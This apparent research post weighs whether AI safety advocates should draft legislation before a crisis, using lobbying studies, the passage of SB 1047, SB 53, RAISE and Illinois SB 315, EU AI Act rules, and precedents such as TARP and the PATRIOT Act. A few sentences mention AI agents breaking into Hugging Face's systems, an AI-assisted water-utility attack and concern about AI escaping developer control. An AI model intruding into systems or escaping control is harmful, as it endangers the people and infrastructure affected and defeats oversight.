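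The evidence on bills is stronger than the evidence on laws. Two people read a summary of each law to decide whether it loosened or tightened restrictions, and they agreed on a category only 52 percent of the time. The researchers used the 37 percent of laws that both readers agreed were clearly one or the other. That comes to slightly less than one law per state per year, so a doubling probably means about one extra law, or fewer. The study could also have missed a modest increase in stricter laws. Because the method compares states with one another, it misses the effect of any shooting that influenced legislation across the whole country at once.

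The study did not measure how well advocates on either side had prepared. In an interview with UCLA Anderson Review, Poliquin said he expected supporters of stricter gun laws to be better informed after future shootings and "ready to promote specific policies", because the movement had become more organised. His prediction applies the pre-positioning hypothesis to guns, and testing it would require data from after 2014. Opponents of stricter laws had also organised, and more than 400 cities and towns had adopted resolutions against enforcing new gun restrictions.

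The gun study supports Buck's argument, based on the Iraq War, that a disaster can help people in power do what they already wanted. AI safety advocates can reduce this risk only by influencing what the majority wants before the disaster, or by having a proposal the majority could accept.

### Lobbyists who wait for a signal

Baumgartner, Larsen-Price and colleagues (2011), in *Congressional and Presidential Effects on the Demand for Lobbying*, argue that lobbyists in Washington mostly go where Congress is already active, rather than trying to create a policy window. Members introduce more than 8,000 bills in each two-year Congress, and only about 400 become law. A serious bill has better odds than 5 percent, because members don't expect all their bills to pass and leaders fold some into larger ones. Even so, existing policy usually stays in place, and an organisation that picks its subject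 at random will waste most of its effort.

To test their argument, the researchers counted registered lobbyists and congressional hearings in 56 subject areas, in six-month periods from 1996 to the early 2000s. They controlled for the number of lobbyists in the previous period, so that permanently busy subjects such as tax did not distort the result. Twenty extra hearings were associated with about four more organisations lobbying for themselves and about 41 more hired lobbying firms, compared with averages of 113 organisations and 234 firms per subject. Organisations with their own lobbyists stayed with a subject from one period to the next, while those with a passing interest seem to have hired a firm when Congress became interested.

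The two counts cover the same six months, so lobbying may have led to some of the hearings. The counts also don't measure who succeeded. They are some evidence that a group already in touch with a committee before the hearings begin has fewer rivals for its attention, and that a latecomer with money can hire people who know the committee.

The order in which groups start lobbying may matter too. Berkhout and Hanegraaff's *Who leads the band?* examines meetings between lobbyists and European Commissioners or their senior staff from 2014 to 2024. Campaigners often hope that a rush of interest in an issue will help them by bringing in the public. To see who set off such rushes, the researchers tested statistically whether meetings with one type of group predict later meetings with another.

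Meetings with business groups led to more meetings with business groups. Non-governmental organisations sometimes followed business groups but rarely led them. As an issue drew more lobbying, business therefore accounted for a larger share of it. Meetings are evidence of access rather than influence, and the European Commission proposes laws in a way that no congressional office does. Still, a small group should not count on an issue's popularity to improve its position.

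### Which legislators to approach when time is short

Lobbyists often approach legislators who already agree with them, since an ally can persuade colleagues. Awad and Minaudier (2022), in *Friendly Lobbying under Time Pressure*, built a mathematical model of when this works. It concerns a lobbyist who wants a bill to pass and a legislature that doesn't yet know whether the bill is a good idea. The events run in this order:

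1. The lobbyist announces how long the research will take and which legislator will see the results.
2. The legislature decides whether to wait for the results or vote at once. Waiting is costly for everyone, including the lobbyist.
3. When the research ends, the chosen legislator sees the evidence in private and recommends a vote for or against. The lobbyist can hide evidence but can't fake it.
4. The other legislators, who know only the recommendation, vote.

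The bill's true benefit is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. Each legislator supports the bill if the benefit is above a personal threshold. Suppose the median legislator, whose vote decides the result, has a threshold of 0.6. Without evidence, the benefit has only a 40 percent chance of being that high, so this legislator votes no.

An ally with a threshold of 0.3 would recommend the bill on much weaker evidence, which helps the lobbyist. But the median legislator knows this and gives the recommendation less weight. To make the recommendation worth waiting for, the lobbyist has to either choose someone less friendly or do longer research, which is more likely to reveal the truth.

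The model gives the results below for a median threshold of 0.6. The penalty for waiting is how much a legislator loses by using all the available time, on a scale where the right decision is worth 1.

| Cost of waiting | Threshold of the legislator who sees the evidence | Share of available time spent on research | Chance that the bill passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 100% | 80% |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 100% | 70% |
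| 0.20 | 0.44 | 72% | 56% |
| 0.30 | 0.59 | 47% | 41% |
| 0.35 | 0.60 (the median legislator) | 62% | 40% |
| above 0.40 | nobody | none | 0% |

When nobody is in a hurry, the lobbyist can work through a close ally and wins 80 percent of the time. As delay becomes more harmful, the lobbyist has to choose a legislator closer to the middle and wins less often. Eventually only the median legislator will do, and working through that legislator is no better for the lobbyist than publishing the evidence. If delay becomes more harmful still, the legislature votes at once and the bill fails. As the harm from delay rises from 0.30 to 0.35, the research gets longer, because the median legislator demands better evidence in return for a more harmful wait.

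Competition between lobbyists has a similar effect. If two lobbyists want opposite results and neither is short of time, one stable outcome is that both do the fullest possible research and take it to the median legislator. Awad and Minaudier also argue that when information arrives slowly, the effect is the same as when delay is harmful. They therefore expect legislators to face more time pressure on new and complex subjects, including AI, than on a familiar one such as the health effects of smoking.

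The model implies that in a crisis an advocate needs to know legislators near the middle, and that a list of sympathetic members will be less useful than before. It also suggests that finishing research early would help, since nobody would have to wait for it, but this goes beyond the model, in which the lobbyist always starts with no evidence. The model leaves out parties, committee chairs and the Senate's 60-vote rule, any of which can matter more than the median legislator. Awad and Minaudier cite earlier evidence that lobbying allies is less useful on prominent issues, which fits their argument, but they did not test the model on data.

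### Before or after

None of these studies compares a group that prepared with a similar group that didn't, so the evidence for working before a crisis is indirect. How strong it looks depends on how fast the legislature moves. In mid-March 2020 most European countries had no income support for people whom the pandemic had put out of work. By mid-April all of them did, so a group that needed a month to get started missed the main decision. After the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* spill, a group had more than a year to hire staff and meet committee aides. In the example from the previous section, spending early was clearly better if a late starter could build only 20 relationships before the window closed. Twenty is a fair guess for a window as short as the one in 2020, but too low for one as long as the one after the spill.

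The evidence that a crisis is necessary is also mixed. Oil spill legislation needed one, and most bills fail in any given Congress. But about 400 bills per Congress become law, and few of them can have been responses to a disaster. According to the gun study, a crisis also produces many more proposals than laws, so even an advocate who has a bill ready when a crisis comes will probably see it fail.

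Small size alone may matter less than it seems. *Viral Lobbying* put a group in its highest category if it had five people working on public affairs, and an AI safety group with a staff of eight could easily qualify. But it would still lack some of what a firm in that category has, such as employees in a legislator's district. The surveys used existing registers and lists of organisations, so they provide little evidence about groups founded during the crisis. Some of the smallest groups may also have had no time to answer a questionnaire, in which case the estimates for groups of that size come from those that were less busy.

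A bigger obstacle is that most AI safety groups are not "affected" in the Covid-19 surveys' sense. An airline in March 2020 could tell a minister how many people it was about to lay off. An AI safety group mostly speaks about harm that might come to everyone, and a new AI law may not touch its own income or members. Unaffected groups gained less from lobbying early. AI safety groups might do better alongside organisations that an incident has directly harmed, such as a hospital or a water company, although none of the studies tested such an alliance.

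Public-interest groups may also get less from the same access. *Policy Influence*, a study of how US agencies write rules, found that coalitions did better when they enlisted more members of Congress, but that those members sided disproportionately with business-led coalitions. It found little evidence that public pressure campaigns directly improved a coalition's chances. The study covers agency rules rather than bills, but it involves the same legislators.

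The next crisis may have nothing to do with AI. Crepaz and colleagues found that some NGOs stopped their advocacy during the pandemic because they understood that their issues were not a priority. An AI safety group that had timed its whole campaign for a crisis would also have to wait for an unrelated one to pass.

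## AI laws passed without a crisis

California, New York and Illinois each enacted a law on the most advanced AI models between September 2025 and July 2026, and no disaster prompted any of them. The laws contradict a literal reading of Friedman's claim that only a crisis produces real change, though a defender of the claim could reply that they are too mild to count as real change. The concessions sponsors made to pass the laws therefore matter, as does how early advocates got involved.

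### California's vetoed bill

In 2023 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, went to a series of "A.I. salons" where young researchers, entrepreneurs and activists discussed the technology's future. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author supported Wiener's later bill, reports that someone asked a former girlfriend of the author to explain AI risk to Wiener. She decided what to say during the drive to his office, and heard a few months later that he had taken it to heart. Neither story involves an organised lobbying campaign.

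Wiener then published an "intent bill", which states a goal and leaves the details for later, and looked for organisations to help him write the rest. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund told 80,000 Hours that the senator contacted his group, Encode Justice (a youth organisation now called Encode AI) and Economic Security California Action. The Center for AI Safety set up its lobbying arm only after policymakers, including Wiener, asked for help, according to a remark by Calvin in Pirate Wires' *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, an article critical of the bill. The group already had technical knowledge to offer. Economic Security California Action cared more about a public computing cluster for academics, and the bill combined both groups' priorities.

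Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. According to Tech Policy Press, the first version would have required developers to determine before release that a model lacked hazardous capabilities. By August, the bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan and pay for a yearly audit, and they would have been liable if they broke the rules and their model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

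By then Wiener had dropped a proposed state regulator and perjury penalties for false statements. Calvin said that Anthropic got much of what it asked for, and that California's budget deficit was another reason to avoid paying for a regulator. He also noticed that the opposition grew louder as Wiener weakened the bill. He thought some opponents cared less about the details than about stopping the first law of its kind.

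Both chambers passed the bill by about three to one. Californians favoured it by 62 to 25 percent in a poll whose wording supporters and opponents had worked out together. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, writing that a law limited to the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. The supporters who spoke to Astral Codex Ten did not believe him. They guessed that wealthy technology investors had swayed him, particularly Ron Conway, who had helped him survive an attempt to remove him from office. Whatever his reason, advocates had won over the legislature and the public but not the governor, who could stop the bill alone.

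### The second Californian bill

After the veto, Newsom appointed a group of experts to advise him on AI rules. Its leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford researcher who had opposed SB 1047. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, mainly protected whistleblowers when he introduced it in early 2025. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) reports that some safety advocates were disappointed that the bill did not require reporting or auditing.

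In July Wiener added requirements to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, based on recommendations from the governor's experts. Encode AI, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project sponsored the bill, so two of the three original groups were still involved. Newsom could no longer object to the general approach without rejecting the advice he had asked for.

The sponsors then made further concessions, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed in a September 2025 analysis, just before the final votes. The bill would now override local rules on the same models, and companies could keep their risk assessments of internally used models out of public view. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million, and the bill's whistleblower protections no longer covered contractors. The San Francisco Public Press reported that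 the governor's experts had recommended protecting contractors. The bill also left out SB 1047's yearly audits and its liability for catastrophes.

Anthropic gave technical help on the bill, and Wiener held talks with TechNet, a trade group for large technology companies. The Assembly passed the bill by 57 to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Newsom signed it exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. Meta, which had opposed SB 1047, called the new law "a positive step" in a statement quoted in KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

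SB 1047's defeat did not discourage California or the next two states to act, though Anton Leicht's worry that it would discourage other states was reasonable in 2024. The defeat led Newsom to commission the report that Wiener then used. Legislators may also have learned from the defeat to ask for less.

### New York

New York State Assembly member Alex Bores wrote the first draft of his Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in August 2024, while SB 1047 was still pending. Bores has a master's degree in computer science and worked in the technology industry for almost ten years, so he needed less outside help than most legislators. In Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety* (2025), he says he sent the draft to all the major developers, received their line-by-line changes, and did the same with a second draft in December. He published the bill in March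 2025 and amended it in May and June.

Bores said in Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* that he acted because AI companies had not kept the safety promises they made to the White House in 2023. His account does not mention an advocate who brought him the idea. His voters were not demanding the bill either. In *The RAISE Act*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said that AI probably wouldn't be near the top of the list if someone polled his Manhattan district on its concerns, although many people were uneasy about it once the subject came up.

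Bores had studied the criticism of SB 1047. Government Technology's *N.Y. State Bill Could Revive Dead California AI Bill* describes a draft that left out SB 1047's new regulator, its public computing cluster and its requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. These changes and the early consultation won him some support in the industry. But he said some venture capital groups in California declined to comment on the drafts and later spent money to kill the bill.

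New York's legislature passed RAISE in June 2025. The state's governor can offer to sign a bill on condition that legislators amend it afterwards, and Governor Kathy Hochul has done this with about one bill in seven, according to MultiState (2025). In December she proposed replacing the whole text of RAISE with the wording of SB 53, California's weaker law. She reportedly threatened a veto if the sponsors refused (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026).

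City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that the compromise kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents, where California allows 15 days. Companies must report when they reasonably believe an incident has occurred. The law also creates a state office to oversee AI developers. The sponsors lost a ban on releasing unsafe models and a threshold based on the cost of computing, which would have covered well-funded companies with little revenue. Bores said they had proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling", and his co-sponsor Andrew Gounardes called the result the strongest law in the country. Both may be right, but the ban on unsafe releases was the only part that could have kept a dangerous model off the market.

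### Illinois

The Illinois bill, SB 315, moved much faster. Legislators announced it on 13 May 2026. The Senate passed it 52 to 5 eight days later, and the House had approved it unanimously by 29 May. Digital Policy Alert lists its introduction as 24 January 2025, probably because the sponsors put new text into an old bill, which is common in Illinois. At least some of the work began before the announcement, since an OpenAI official discussed the subject with a Senate committee in April.

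The bill could move quickly because most of its text already existed. Illinois legislators modelled it on the laws in California and New York, and Capitol News Illinois' *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that industry lobbyists had urged them to create a common standard. Bores had used the same method on a smaller scale when he copied a Californian law on who owns the inventions that employees make in their own time. Technology companies supported his version, although it limited them, because they already had to comply with the same rule in California.

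Secure AI, which had co-sponsored SB 53, helped shape the Illinois bill. It contributed to the May amendments, as did Anthropic, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency management agency. The amendments specified who could carry out audits, stated that the bill created no civil liability, and moved a deadline from 2027 to 2028. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), most of the law takes effect in January 2027, while the duties on safety frameworks and audits take effect separately.

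The yearly outside audits required in Illinois were new in American law. TechNet objected that no accepted standards for such audits existed, and a coalition of startups complained that Illinois was departing from the common text. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill anyway. Yearly audits had failed in California as part of SB 1047 in 2024, and within two years they became law in Illinois. The auditor checks only whether a company follows its own safety plan, though, and Secure AI's policy director, Scott Wisor, pointed out that a company could follow its plan and still release something risky.

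Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026, before Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that AI agents had broken into its systems. Illinois legislators could cite smaller incidents, however. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) quotes the House sponsor on a mass shooting that he described as AI-inspired and on an AI-assisted attack on a water utility. The Senate sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, instead emphasised that Illinois was "not willing to wait for Congress to act".

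### The European Union before and after ChatGPT

In the EU, a product launch created some of the political pressure that a crisis would have. The European Commission's draft AI Act, proposed in April 2021, regulated AI mainly by its use, with strict rules for areas such as hiring and policing. It put no specific duties on developers of general-purpose models, which other companies can adapt to many uses. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, argued in its response that summer that the Act should cover such systems.

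National governments changed their position on whether the EU AI Act should cover general-purpose systems. A compromise text in November 2021 largely exempted these systems, and another in the spring of 2022 placed some duties on their developers. On 6 December 2022 the governments adopted a joint position that covered general-purpose systems but left most of the details for later. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days earlier, too late to have had much effect on that text.

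The EU AI Act's detailed rules for general-purpose models came after ChatGPT's release. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for separate duties on developers of the models underlying such products. France, Germany and Italy resisted in November, preferring codes of conduct, but negotiators agreed on binding rules in December. All developers of general-purpose models must document them. Developers whose models pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, must also test for serious dangers and report incidents.

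Advocates had therefore helped to put general-purpose AI on the agenda before most politicians had used a chatbot. Academics and some governments also pressed for this, and nobody can separate the institute's influence from theirs. ChatGPT gave negotiators a reason to settle a question they had postponed, though it was not a focusing event because it had not harmed the public on a large scale.

### A research question in a defence bill

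Congress has passed nothing like the state laws, but small provisions can get through. In *How Policy Changes are Effectively Implemented within the US Government*, Austin Carson, founder of the Washington non-profit SeedAI, describes one that took three years of talks. The idea dated from around 2017, when he ran another think tank. He wanted the military to study what could go wrong when several language models work together on top of the systems that help commanders make decisions and an enemy tries to interfere.

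Carson chose the annual defence bill and insisted on a "rifle shot", one specific question for one agency, rather than a proposal for a whole new department. The request confused several members of Congress. Representative Ro Khanna, who had already asked about the subject, agreed to push it. It almost passed, but DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, objected. Carson learned that DARPA disliked being told what to study, particularly if anyone else had already looked into it.

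The proposal failed again in the second year. In the third year, the Senate held a series of forums on AI, and people had begun to think about AI agents. Carson redirected the text to a different Pentagon office, and it passed. The office had up to a year to consider the question before acting. Carson later learned that DARPA had started a programme on the subject without telling him.

Carson credits the three years of pressure for much of this. He may be right, but DARPA may have become interested for the same reason as everyone else, and he is the only source for most of this account. He did at least learn from the two failures whom not to name in the text, which he could hardly have learned without putting the proposal forward.

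### Defeating the moratorium on state laws

In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws to a large budget bill. The sponsors of RAISE protested in a statement published by the New York State Senate that no industry should escape oversight for a decade. The House passed the bill on 22 May. On 1 July, about seven weeks after the moratorium appeared, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

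Most of the opponents already had an organisation and a reason to object. Within days, 40 state attorneys general from both parties signed a joint letter, which their national association could circulate quickly. In early June, 260 state legislators from all 50 states signed another, and 17 Republican governors followed late that month. Child-safety groups wanted to keep state laws that protect children online, and musicians wanted to keep a Tennessee law against imitating singers' voices with AI. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee backed out of a compromise with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter, and then led the amendment to strike the moratorium.

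AI safety groups joined this coalition, but they did not have to build it. The opposition was smaller than the 99 votes suggest, because Cruz himself voted for removal after the compromise collapsed. Stopping a provision is also easier than passing one. A second attempt in Congress had failed by early December 2025, according to Transformer, and President Trump then signed an executive order on the subject.

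### What the sponsors gave up

| Measure | First known approach or draft | Outcome | Time taken | Main concessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Conversations with Wiener, 2023 | Vetoed September 2024 | About 1 year | State regulator, perjury penalty |
| SB 53 | The same conversations | Signed September 2025 | About 2 years | SB 1047's audits and liability; higher fines; cover for contractors |
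| RAISE Act | Bores's draft, August 2024 | Signed December 2025 | 16 months | Ban on unsafe releases; threshold based on computing cost |
| SB 315 | Committee testimony, April 2026 | Signed July 2026 | At least 3 months | Later deadline; no civil liability |
| EU rules on general-purpose models | Future of Life Institute's response, 2021 | Adopted 2024 | About 3 years | Strictest duties only for the largest models |
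| Defence research provision | Idea from 2017, then talks with members | Passed after the 2023 Senate forums | 3 years of talks | A different agency |

American states enacted duties to publish a plan and report incidents, but not provisions that would stop a release or make a company pay for a catastrophe. The enacted duties largely resemble what the biggest developers had already promised to do. A supporter of Friedman's view can fairly argue that ordinary politics produced only laws that the largest companies could accept. The Illinois audits are evidence against this, although those companies accepted them too.

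The states also had the advantage of passing more laws than Congress. Bores told Tech Brew that Congress passed 27 laws in 2023 and New York passed 774. A legislature that passes hundreds of laws a year is more likely to pass an AI bill without a crisis. The only new federal measure in the table, Carson's provision, was a request for a study.

### The bills that did not pass

Every enacted law in the table had people working on it well before it passed, but so did many bills that failed. Nobody has counted how many of the failed bills among the 1,346 state AI bills of 2026 had early advocates. If half did, an early start would look much less valuable than it does in the table.

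SB 1047 is the best-known failure, but it led to a successor. Other failed bills led to less. Bores also sponsored a New York AI Consumer Protection Act, based on a law that Colorado had passed, which was in committee when City & State (2025) interviewed him in March. *As New York legislature adjourns, the RAISE Act awaits Gov. Hochul’s signature* (2025) reports that several AI bills came close that session, and names only RAISE as passing both chambers. Bores therefore succeeded with one bill and not the other, although he had the same expertise and a text borrowed from another state each time. The Center for AI Policy's model bill never became law either.

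In late 2025 Bores mentioned similar efforts in Massachusetts, Vermont and Colorado. None of those states was among the three that Illinois legislators counted in July 2026 as sharing a standard.

The sponsors were also unusual. Wiener sought out discussions of AI risk in his spare time, and Bores had a degree in machine learning. Democrats controlled the legislature and the governor's office in all three states. An advocate who starts equally early with a less interested legislator in a divided state should expect worse odds. Their effort may never produce a bill, in which case even a complete list of failed bills would omit it.

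## Drafting proposals before they are needed

Advocates can't control when a legislature will want a proposal, but they can decide how much of one to draft in advance. The work runs from picking a problem to keeping a finished bill up to date, and a small group may do better to stop partway.

### From a problem to one page

Drafting starts with a problem that a legislator's office already recognises. An advocate may worry most about an AI system escaping its developer's control, while a legislator's aide worries about hackers attacking hospitals. A rule that makes AI companies report break-ins by their own systems would address both concerns, and the aide could support it without sharing the advocate's view of the future. LawAI, a legal research institute, reports that Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, came to support a broad AI safety bill because of the hacking abilities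 of the AI model Mythos.

The proposal then has to fit on one page. It should describe the problem in two or three sentences, specify who would have to do what, name the agency in charge, estimate the cost and end with the request. An aide who covers several subjects can read a page between meetings and forward it to a colleague on a committee. Writing the page also shows whether the group's members agree enough to support the same bill.

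Next, the group has to decide which provisions it can't give up. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a report for the London think tank Chatham House, looks at how governments could reach international agreements on AI after a crisis. It proposes, among other things, writing an "off-the-shelf" agreement in advance and fixing its scope and function in the earliest version, or "zero draft". In a national bill, the scope would be the companies and events it covers, and the function would be what it lets the government do. The group can negotiate most other things, such as the start date or the size of the fines.

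When Governor Hochul proposed replacing the whole text of New York's RAISE Act, the sponsors kept a 72-hour reporting deadline and lost the ban on unsafe releases. A group that hasn't ranked its provisions beforehand has to do it in hurried phone calls during the negotiations. Groups should also keep their rankings private, because an opponent who knows which provisions a group would give up will ask for all of them.

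### From one page to a bill

Advocates who draft statutory text have to settle questions that a plain-English proposal can leave open. For example, a court couldn't apply "AI companies must promptly report serious incidents" without knowing which companies are AI companies, how soon they must report and which incidents are serious. The drafter also has to decide who enforces the duty, when it begins, which existing laws it changes and whether it overrides state law.

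Committee staff can often spot a flaw in a draft quickly. They know which agency has people to do the work, whether an older law already covers part of it, and whether the bill would go to their committee or another one. Once an interested member sends the draft to the House's official drafters, the drafters may rewrite every sentence. The group should then check that the meaning is intact rather than defend its own wording.

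Members sometimes circulate a "discussion draft" before they introduce a bill. Trahan's bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, took this form after months of negotiation with Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. The draft was meant to collect reactions while the text was still easy to change.

The same bill shows that getting a sponsor from each party can mean accepting a provision that some groups oppose. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a bill that overrode state AI laws, according to LawAI. The groups that wrote to the Senate in September 2026 opposed that provision. But a measure backed by only one party may not last. A participant in the discussion of *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* argued that advocates need some Republicans to endorse a policy publicly before it takes effect, and criticised the push for President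 Biden's executive order on AI on those grounds. President Trump revoked that order when he returned to office.

Finally, somebody has to keep the draft current. A group could review it at the start of each Congress and whenever a state passes a similar law or developers start building AI in a new way. Each version should be dated so that an aide who finds one in an old email can tell whether to ask for a newer one.

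### Which document to have ready

| Document | What it contains | When it is most useful | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memo | One or two pages on the problem and the remedy | First meetings, and the first days of a crisis | Somebody else writes the provisions |
| Section-by-section outline | A sentence or two on each section of a future bill | Negotiations with committee staff and allies | Disputes over definitions stay hidden |
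| Full text | Complete statutory language | When a sponsor is ready, or an office has few staff | Slow to write, quick to go out of date, and easy to attack line by line |
| Amendment to a moving bill | A short provision that fits one version of another bill | When a must-pass bill is under negotiation | Useless once that bill passes or its text changes |

Most groups could reasonably prepare an outline of the whole proposal and full text for one or two provisions that could stand alone. Austin Carson's research question for the Pentagon was short enough to go into a defence bill, and when an agency objected, he could redirect it to a different office more easily than he could have redirected most complete bills. In the UK Parliament, an amendment can be a "new clause" (NC), such as the AI amendment NC12 of March 2026. An MP can use one to raise a subject in debate on a government bill without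 first winning a slot for their own bill.

### The 2008 bank rescue

*The Pre-Positioning Problem* cites the Troubled Asset Relief Program, the $700 billion bank rescue of October 2008, as a standard example of early drafting. It says the law's terms came largely from a three-page proposal that the US Treasury had written months before the crisis. But officials who were there describe the three-page proposal and the plan written months earlier as two separate documents.

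The earlier document was a memo. Swagel (2009), then a Treasury official, recalls writing it with his colleague Neel Kashkari in March and April 2008, after the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed. It went through more than a dozen versions as they discussed it with others at the Treasury and the Federal Reserve. They listed four options:

- buy the banks' bad mortgage assets;
- insure those assets;
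- put money directly into banks in return for shares;
- refinance risky mortgages into loans with a government guarantee.

All four needed Congress to act, and Swagel saw no chance of that while the economy was still growing. That April, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson took both men to see Federal Reserve Chairman Ben Bernanke about the plan, according to Bank Director's *Break the Glass*.

The Treasury sent the three-page draft law to Congress on 20 September, five days after the bank Lehman Brothers failed. It would have provided $700 billion to buy mortgage-related assets and stopped any court from reviewing the secretary's decisions. Swagel says the Treasury meant it only as a starting point, and he came to see its brevity as a mistake. The clause about courts caused an uproar, and Congress responded by adding an inspector general, a congressional panel and audits by the Government Accountability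 Office. Members also added limits on executives' pay, and their staff insisted that the government receive rights to buy shares in companies it helped.

The House rejected the bill on 29 September by 228 votes to 205, and share prices fell almost 9 percent that day. Four days later it approved an amended version by 263 to 171. The bill became law 13 days after the three-page draft and about six months after the memo.

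Even then, the Treasury did not carry out the plan it had asked Congress to fund. Jester, Nason and Norton (2018) write in *Recapitalizing the Banking System* that they and other officials dropped asset purchases within days. Banks held more than 20,000 kinds of mortgage security, and the Treasury's advisers thought it would take until December to hold test auctions for even a few hundred million dollars' worth. Officials instead bought shares in banks, another option from the memo. They could do so because the final law let the secretary, after consulting the Federal Reserve's chairman, buy "any other financial instrument" if financial stability required it. The fund eventually put money into nearly 700 lenders, according to Brookings (2018).

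Early work helped mostly by giving officials a second option when their first proved too slow. It did not supply the text of the law. A broad grant of power also suited the officials who would use it. Advocates who want firm duties on AI companies may be less happy to let whoever runs the agency choose the measures.

Outsiders had some influence. Swagel traces the idea of buying bad assets to people in the financial markets, who kept suggesting it to the Treasury. Martin Feldstein, a prominent economist, had less success with a plan he published in the *Wall Street Journal* in March 2008. He wanted the government to offer every homeowner a loan to pay off part of their mortgage. Treasury staff were interested enough to check how well the tax authorities collected similar debts, but the plan had little political support and they took it no further.

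### Surveillance powers after September 2001

The PATRIOT Act is a better example of old proposals becoming law. President Bush signed it on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the 11 September attacks. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group that opposed much of the Act, says that many of its electronic surveillance provisions predated the attacks and had already been heavily criticized.

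The Congressional Record's *USA PATRIOT Act of 2001* (2001) includes a specific case that Patrick Leahy, the Senate Judiciary Committee chairman who negotiated the bill, described in the final debate. In May 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Joseph Lieberman proposed wider emergency wiretaps and a definition of domestic terrorism. Republicans, including John Ashcroft, voted against his amendment, and the Senate set it aside. In 2001 Ashcroft, by then attorney general, gave Congress the administration's anti-terrorism proposal, and that year's Act included a definition very similar to Lieberman's. In 1996 the House also removed wiretapping provisions from another anti-terrorism bill after civil-liberties groups protested, as EPIC noted at the time.

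Leahy also used the occasion to pass earlier proposals. On 10 September 2001 he had complained to the Senate that it was neglecting a bill he had written with Edward Kennedy to help victims of crime. Six weeks later, substantial parts of that bill were in the PATRIOT Act, along with a measure on aid to victims of terrorism that he had been forced to drop a year earlier. Most of those provisions would have been just as relevant before the attacks. Leahy had them ready and, as chairman of the committee, took part in negotiating the act.

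Negotiators nevertheless changed a good deal in six weeks. The administration wanted to detain non-citizens indefinitely, but the Senate's bill limited detention without charge to seven days, according to PBS (2001). Congress added rules on money laundering and set several of the surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. The Congressional Research Service's *USA PATRIOT Act Sunset* lists these powers section by section. Leahy regarded the result as a real improvement, but EPIC thought the Senate's bill had lost many of the concessions he had won earlier.

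The drafts also show some outside influence. The law firm Piper Marbury Rudnick & Wolfe's *Analysis of Sensenbrener-Conyers Bill* (2001) compares a House draft of 1 October with the administration's draft of 21 September, and identifies two changes as attempts to address issues raised by NetCoalition, an internet industry group. NetCoalition had lawyers who could read the administration's text clause by clause, and it got its concerns considered within ten days by responding to that draft rather than writing its own bill.

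These sources show that some of the Act's provisions were old text and that people already in office had proposed them. None of the sources measures what share of the Act was old text.

### Two commissions

The Cyberspace Solarium Commission is the closest precedent for what AI safety groups hope to do. Congress created it in the annual defence law for 2019 to develop a strategy against cyberattacks. Its March 2020 report made more than 80 recommendations, and it later published draft legislation for dozens of them. In December 2020, news broke that hackers had entered government networks through software from the company SolarWinds. In March 2022, Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents, as the commission had recommended.

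But this sequence supports crisis planning less than it seems to. The largest group of the commission's recommendations, about 25, became law in the defence bill that Congress passed on 11 December 2020, two days before SolarWinds became public. The commission had succeeded by having text ready for a must-pass bill, without the help of a crisis. The incident reporting requirement did have a crisis behind it, but it took another 15 months. During that time, the Colonial Pipeline attack happened and an attempt to put the requirement into the next defence bill failed. The requirement passed in a large spending bill two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine.

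*The Pre-Positioning Problem* reports that roughly 80 percent of the commission's recommendations took effect over five years. The count comes from the commission's successor organisation, whose 80 percent figure includes recommendations that were only close to taking effect. Many of the 80-odd recommendations were requests to agencies rather than laws.

Four of the commission's 14 members were serving in Congress, including its two chairs, Senator Angus King and Representative Mike Gallagher. Unlike outside advocates, they could introduce the commission's recommendations themselves and negotiate over the defence bill as colleagues of the people writing it.

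The National Security Commission on AI, which the same defence law created, is a useful comparison because it worked on AI and had no disaster to point to. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it, and its 15 members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. It sent recommendations to Congress while it was still working, and its final report of March 2021 included draft legislative language in an appendix. Congress adopted some of its proposals through defence bills, including a task force to plan shared computing resources for researchers. When the commission closed in October 2021, Congress had not created the academy for government technologists that the commission wanted. Proposals that fitted an existing budget and agency did better than those that required a new institution. The commission's members were from outside Congress, but Congress and the administration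 had appointed them and expected their advice.

| | Bank rescue | PATRIOT Act | Cyber-incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared beforehand | A memo with four options | Earlier bills and amendments | A recommendation from an official commission |
| From event to law | 18 days after Lehman's failure | 45 days | 15 months after SolarWinds |
| What carried over | The options, though not the three-page text | At least one definition and much of a victims' bill | The basic idea of a national reporting duty |
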